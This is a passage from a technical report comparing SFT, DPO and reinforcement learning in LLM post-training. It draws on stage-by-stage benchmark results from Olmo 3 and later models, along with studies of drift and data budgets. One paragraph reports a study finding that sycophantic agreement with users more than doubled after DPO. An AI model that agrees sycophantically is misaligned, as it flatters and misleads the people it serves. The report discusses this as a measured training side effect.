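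Like clipping, CAPO does not bound the total drift from the base model. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved. A hundred updates of 0.0001 nats each add up to about 0.01 nats if their directions are unrelated, but to about 1 nat if they all point the same way. CAPO may therefore prevent collapse but still let a model drift far enough to forget. Melo and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and science questions, so its effect on unrelated abilities is unknown.

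## Evidence from released models and from using the methods in sequence

Developers who release models usually apply SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning one after another rather than choosing between them, and some publish the model's scores after each stage. These scores show what a method added to a model already trained in earlier stages, but not which method would do best alone, because each stage starts from a different model and uses different data.

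The order of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards became common after the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used it for Tülu 3 in 2024. Ai2 kept these stages for OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), but used GRPO instead of PPO in the last stage for the 32B model. DeepSeek did not use DPO for R1-Zero or R1 (January 2025). It trained R1-Zero by RL directly from a pretrained model, and alternated between SFT and RL for R1.

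### Olmo 3 after each stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents Ai2's next models in unusual detail. They include Think models, which write long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The RL stage used a version of GRPO with no drift penalty, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat.

Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RL, in that order. PopQA tests recall of facts. For the 32B Think model, the RL score is for Olmo 3.1, which continued the RL run from 750 steps to 2,300.

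| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.2 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 / 74.6 / 71.6 | 73.5 / 76.0 / 80.6 | 6.7 / 23.5 / 44.3 | 12.7 / 35.2 / 67.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 78.1 | 7.2 / 20.4 / 32.5 | 8.2 / 23.3 / 57.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 / 75.9 / 88.2 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 93.8 | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 | 87.7 / 87.3 / 88.8 |
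| MMLU | 74.9 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 85.3 / 85.2 / 86.4 | 67.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 | 79.0 / 81.9 / 80.9 |
| PopQA | 20.8 / 24.7 / 23.7 | 33.1 / 37.0 / 30.9 | 16.5 / 20.7 / 14.1 | 23.7 / 28.5 / 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 69.1 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 |

DPO raised both AIME scores in all four models, even in the Think models, which had already trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples. RL then raised AIME 2025 scores in all four. The gains were much larger in the Instruct models, which had more room to improve. Longer answers may explain part of those larger gains. The better response in Ai2's preference data was often the longer one, and Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length only for chat and multi-turn conversations.

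Two of the 7B Think model's mathematics scores fell, MATH by 2 points after DPO and AIME 2024 by 3 points after RL. Repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points on MATH and 0.54 on AIME 2024, so random sampling of answers is unlikely to explain either fall.

Outside mathematics, RL lowered PopQA scores in every model and AlpacaEval scores in three of the four. As the long 32B run continued from step 750 to step 2,300, AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1% while AlpacaEval fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, which erased all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. Over the same steps, MMLU rose by a point and the safety score by almost 15, so the decline was not general.

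The largest drop in mathematics accuracy came from an SFT stage that deliberately taught models to answer without long reasoning. The Instruct models start from the Think models after SFT and then go through this second round of SFT, which lowered AIME 2025 accuracy at 7B from 57.6% to 7.2%. Starting from the Think model still helped, as a development version of the 7B Instruct model scored 65.9% on MATH with the earlier reasoning stage and 60.3% without it.

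Some regressions are in behavior that the benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and that RL did not undo the increase. Much of the increase seems to come from the choice of preference pairs, because training only on pairs judged by a GPT model gave a lower rate than training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model.

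### Why DPO helped where more SFT did not

Ai2's preference pairs for the Think models are far from on-policy. Qwen3 32B generated every preferred response, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one. Starting from a development version of the 7B model that had already been through SFT, Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the preferred responses were useful on their own.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
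|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT stage only | 71.0 | 58.8 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| More SFT, on the preferred responses | 61.0 | 52.8 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 75.7 | 66.3 | 75.2 | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven. Qwen3 32B scores 71.0% on AIME 2025, so the student got worse by imitating a stronger model. The team attributes the decline to these responses being weaker than the ones in the first SFT stage. DPO could still learn from the difference between the two responses in each pair, because faults that the 32B and 0.6B models share largely cancel out, leaving what the stronger model does better.

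That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the extra SFT moved the model further than DPO did. In earlier experiments, SFT's side effects depended heavily on its learning rate. Measuring drift in both models, or running the extra SFT at several learning rates, would help distinguish the two explanations.

In tests on the Instruct model, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic-puzzle benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and further training either did not help or lowered them. AIME 2024 scores were still rising at that point, so the best place to stop DPO for mathematics may be too late for other abilities.

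### Starting RL from the SFT model or the DPO model

Whether the DPO stage is worth keeping depends on how much of its gain remains after RL. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RL from each of two 7B Think checkpoints, one taken after SFT and the other after DPO.

| Stages | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 57.6 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
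| SFT, RL | 70.0 | 62.4 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 73.2 | 64.2 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

After RL, the DPO model scored 2.2 points higher on average than the SFT model. RL added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so the DPO model's final lead came from its higher score before RL. These gains contradict the statement by Ettinger and colleagues that RL brings greater improvements after DPO.

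The case for using all three stages is weaker for mathematics alone. The two AIME scores average 68.7% after SFT and DPO, and RL did not change that average. RL mostly improved instruction following and general knowledge. The evidence is limited because each row reports a single run and the three-stage model had more training than the model that skipped DPO.

The DPO model did have one property that suits it to RL. Its pass@k on AIME was higher than the SFT model's at every k up to 32, so more of its groups of rollouts should contain a correct answer. This was true even though its responses had lower entropy, which is a reason not to treat low entropy as proof that a model has lost solutions.

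A high score after DPO doesn't guarantee a good starting point for RL. For the 7B Instruct model, limiting the length of preferred responses lowered mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after RL. The team suspects that the 8,000-token limit on rollouts favoured a model that reached its answers in fewer words. RL from the higher-scoring DPO model tended to become unstable sooner.

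### Successors in 2026 and other orders

Later developers have rearranged the stages. In the clearest example, *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model from scratch. They replaced the first SFT stage with distillation, in which the model learns a teacher's probabilities for each token as well as its text. They then applied DPO, followed by two rounds of RL, two short rounds of SFT and a final round of RL.

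| Stage | AIME 2026 | BeyondAIME | ArXivMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 81.7 | 57.2 | 20.1 |
| DPO | 83.5 | 52.3 | 15.4 |
| First RL | 87.5 | 65.3 | 25.1 |
| Second RL | 87.4 | 65.3 | 24.1 |
| SFT, averaged with earlier model | 91.4 | 72.4 | 23.5 |
| Third RL | 94.0 | 74.3 | 25.1 |

DPO appears to have harmed this model, lowering four of the seven mathematics scores that Prignano and colleagues report. The preference pairs were the mathematics part of a set that Ai2 had built for Olmo 3, so the same kind of data affected the two models differently.

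But the scores in the first four rows come from tests that cut responses off at 61,440 tokens. In tests with about twice that limit, DPO raised the model's average response to an ArXivMath problem from 40,908 tokens to 65,128, which is over the lower limit. The first RL run then cut the average to 34,097. Truncated responses may explain some of the fall in scores after DPO and some of the recovery after RL. The limit also rose between the second RL run and the SFT stage, so the gain in that row isn't due to SFT alone.

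When the second RL run stopped improving, Prignano and colleagues wrote new problems in the model's weakest areas for the later rounds of SFT. They then averaged the parameters of the models before and after SFT, to gain the new skills without losing the behaviour that RL had reinforced. The last RL run improved every score. Unlike GRPO, it used a second network to evaluate progress partway through a solution, and the team credits the improvement to that network and the better starting point together.

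*Limite 1B* reports no general benchmarks to compare with these gains, but it warns that the model sometimes misreads requests outside mathematics or answers a vaguely related mathematics problem instead.

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports a bigger contribution from the preference stage. The model's AIME 2026 score was 47% before post-training, 53% after SFT and 70% after APO, a method related to DPO. On a 30-problem test, those scores equal about 14, 16 and 21 correct answers, so SFT's gain was about two problems. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, hardly changed with SFT (50.4% to 50.7%) and rose to 57.3% with APO.

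Other projects put preference training after RL or leave out RL. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) uses SFT, then RL with verifiable rewards, then DPO. DPO serves there to align the model's behaviour, whereas Ai2 used it mainly to improve reasoning. The 8B model also had a final round of self-distillation to follow a published charter of values. Ai2's *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reused the Olmo 3 Instruct recipe on a new architecture but stopped after DPO. Nobody seems to have run the same data through DPO and RL in both orders, so the choice rests on each developer's aims and experience.

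### How selection shapes the published gains

A stage-by-stage table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because in practice almost everything else changes between stages too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, lists about 200,000 preference pairs for the Think model's DPO stage and about 105,000 prompts for RL. About 30,000 of the RL prompts were instruction-following tasks with constraints partly drawn from IFEval. The 7B model's 12-point gain on IFEval after RL therefore reflects the training data as well as the method.

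The stages also use very different amounts of computing. For the 32B Think model, Ai2 assigned 20 machines to generating rollouts and another 8 to updating the model. The first RL run on the 7B model took about 15 days. DPO might have contributed more if it had received the same resources, for example to generate and check fresh pairs.

The selection of checkpoints also inflates the published scores, as in several of the earlier studies. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates for SFT and merged two of the resulting models. For DPO they varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, and for the Instruct model they started RL from two DPO candidates. They based these choices on benchmark scores and informal conversations with the models.

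Reporting only selected checkpoints can also hide a later collapse. Prignano and colleagues' scores for the three RL stages come from checkpoints they chose partway through longer runs. The first two runs later collapsed, and they kept the models from updates 213 and 179. They also plotted the rest of each run, but most developers publish only the model they release, and they would probably drop a stage that lowered the scores from the final recipe. The share of successful stages is therefore probably higher in the published record than in everything developers run.

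### Public models trained with SFT or RL

Comparing many finished models avoids relying on one developer's choices. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 public models trained in mathematical reasoning. They grouped the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, programming and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as answering questions about a conversation).

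The transferability index is a model's average relative gain on one group of tests, expressed as a percentage of its average relative gain in mathematics. A negative value means that the model got worse on that group while improving in mathematics. Models trained with RL consistently had higher values than those trained with SFT, which often had negative values on tasks that need little reasoning. The models also differed in size, starting point and data, but none of these factors separated high values from low ones as consistently as the training method did.

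The survey can't show that the method caused the difference, so Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, with or without long "thinking", and a program kept the correct ones. GRPO used only the final answers. The table gives the average over four tests in each group.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
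|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT without thinking | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The individual scores for other reasoning average 44.1 and 51.0 in the last two rows, although the paper prints 45.2 and 60.0.)

GRPO scored highest in all three groups. Its lead over SFT with thinking was only 4 points in mathematics but 32 points on the tasks that need little reasoning. The 32-point gap probably overstates how much ability the SFT model lost. Both SFT models scored below 4% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented facts and usually takes yes-or-no answers. Random guessing would score far higher, so the models were probably answering in a form the scorer could not read. A user would still find such a model unhelpful, but a little training on answer format might restore much of the score.

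The index can mislead because it divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain exaggerates losses elsewhere. On the last group, scores fell by an average of 45% after SFT without thinking and 65% after SFT with thinking, but the index is −250 for the first and −41 for the second. SFT without thinking has the worse index only because it gained so little in mathematics.

### How far the controlled models moved

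The same experiment measured drift in three ways, the first of which was KL divergence from the base model. On MATH-500, the divergence was 0.084 for GRPO and 0.372 for SFT without thinking, about 4 times as large. On IFEval, which is unrelated to the training problems, it was 0.019 for GRPO and 0.283 for SFT without thinking, about 15 times as large.

The second measure is how far each token's rank shifts from the top of the base model's ranking. The trained model writes a response, and the base model then ranks each token in it among the alternatives. A token that the base model ranks first has not shifted. The average shift was 0.98 places for GRPO and 10.6 for SFT without thinking. In one example, a request for a resignation email, 14 tokens shifted in the GRPO model's response and 158 in an SFT model's. The shifted words in the SFT response included many like "Wait" and "Alternatively",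 carried over from mathematics. Longer responses tend to contain more shifted tokens, so the average shift is a fairer comparison than these counts.

For the third, Huan and colleagues reduced the model's internal activations at each layer to two dimensions by principal component analysis, and measured how far their centre had moved. GRPO moved it least in every group of tests:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
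|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

The activation shifts in the last column predict losses in performance poorly. GRPO and SFT with thinking moved the activations almost equally far, yet the GRPO model improved by 7.5 points on those tasks and the SFT model lost more than 24. SFT without thinking moved them three times as far but lost less than SFT with thinking. The shifts are measured in only two dimensions, which probably leave out much of what matters, and a large shift can be harmless if it changes style more than content.

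### Dividing a budget between SFT and the next stage

A developer who trains in two stages has to decide how much data each stage should get. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave SFT 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a fixed number of examples and DPO or GRPO the rest. They used Llama and Qwen models of up to 14B parameters, with LoRA and up to 15,000 examples in most experiments. The mathematics task was GSM8K, and the others were instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness.

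The researchers defined a near-optimal region rather than looking for one best split. The region contains every split that scores at least a chosen share of the best score. If the best split scores 80%, a tolerance of 5% accepts any split that scores at least 76%. With a tolerance of 10%, the region covered 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits on most tasks. Results with GRPO were similar to those with DPO but fluctuated more.

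The region was generally wider for larger models, partly because the tolerance is a percentage of the best score. A 10% tolerance allows a loss of 4 points when the best score is 40% and 8 points when it is 80%. Wang and colleagues accept this and don't claim that larger models are less sensitive to the split.

They also propose a way to choose the split with little compute. The developer tries the five splits on the smallest model of a family, takes the middle of its near-optimal region, and uses that split for the large model. This met a 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases and a 10% tolerance in 97.1%. The near-optimal regions are so wide that an even split would often succeed without any small runs, so the fair test is whether the procedure beats it. A 10% tolerance is also generous enough to hide most of the differences between methods in the head-to-head experiments.

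The split with no SFT consistently did worse than the others on the mathematics task, so the researchers left it out when they varied the price of SFT examples. Some SFT before DPO therefore seems worth paying for. As SFT examples became more expensive, up to ten times the price of a preference pair, the range of near-optimal splits generally widened, so the exact split mattered even less.

The budget counts examples but not computing. That is reasonable for SFT and DPO, where the researchers put the cost of training at no more than $0.0003 per example, compared with $0.50 to $1 for a human annotation or about $0.001 for a synthetic one. But GRPO on mathematics needs only a final answer for each problem, which is cheap to obtain, so generating the rollouts could cost more than the data.
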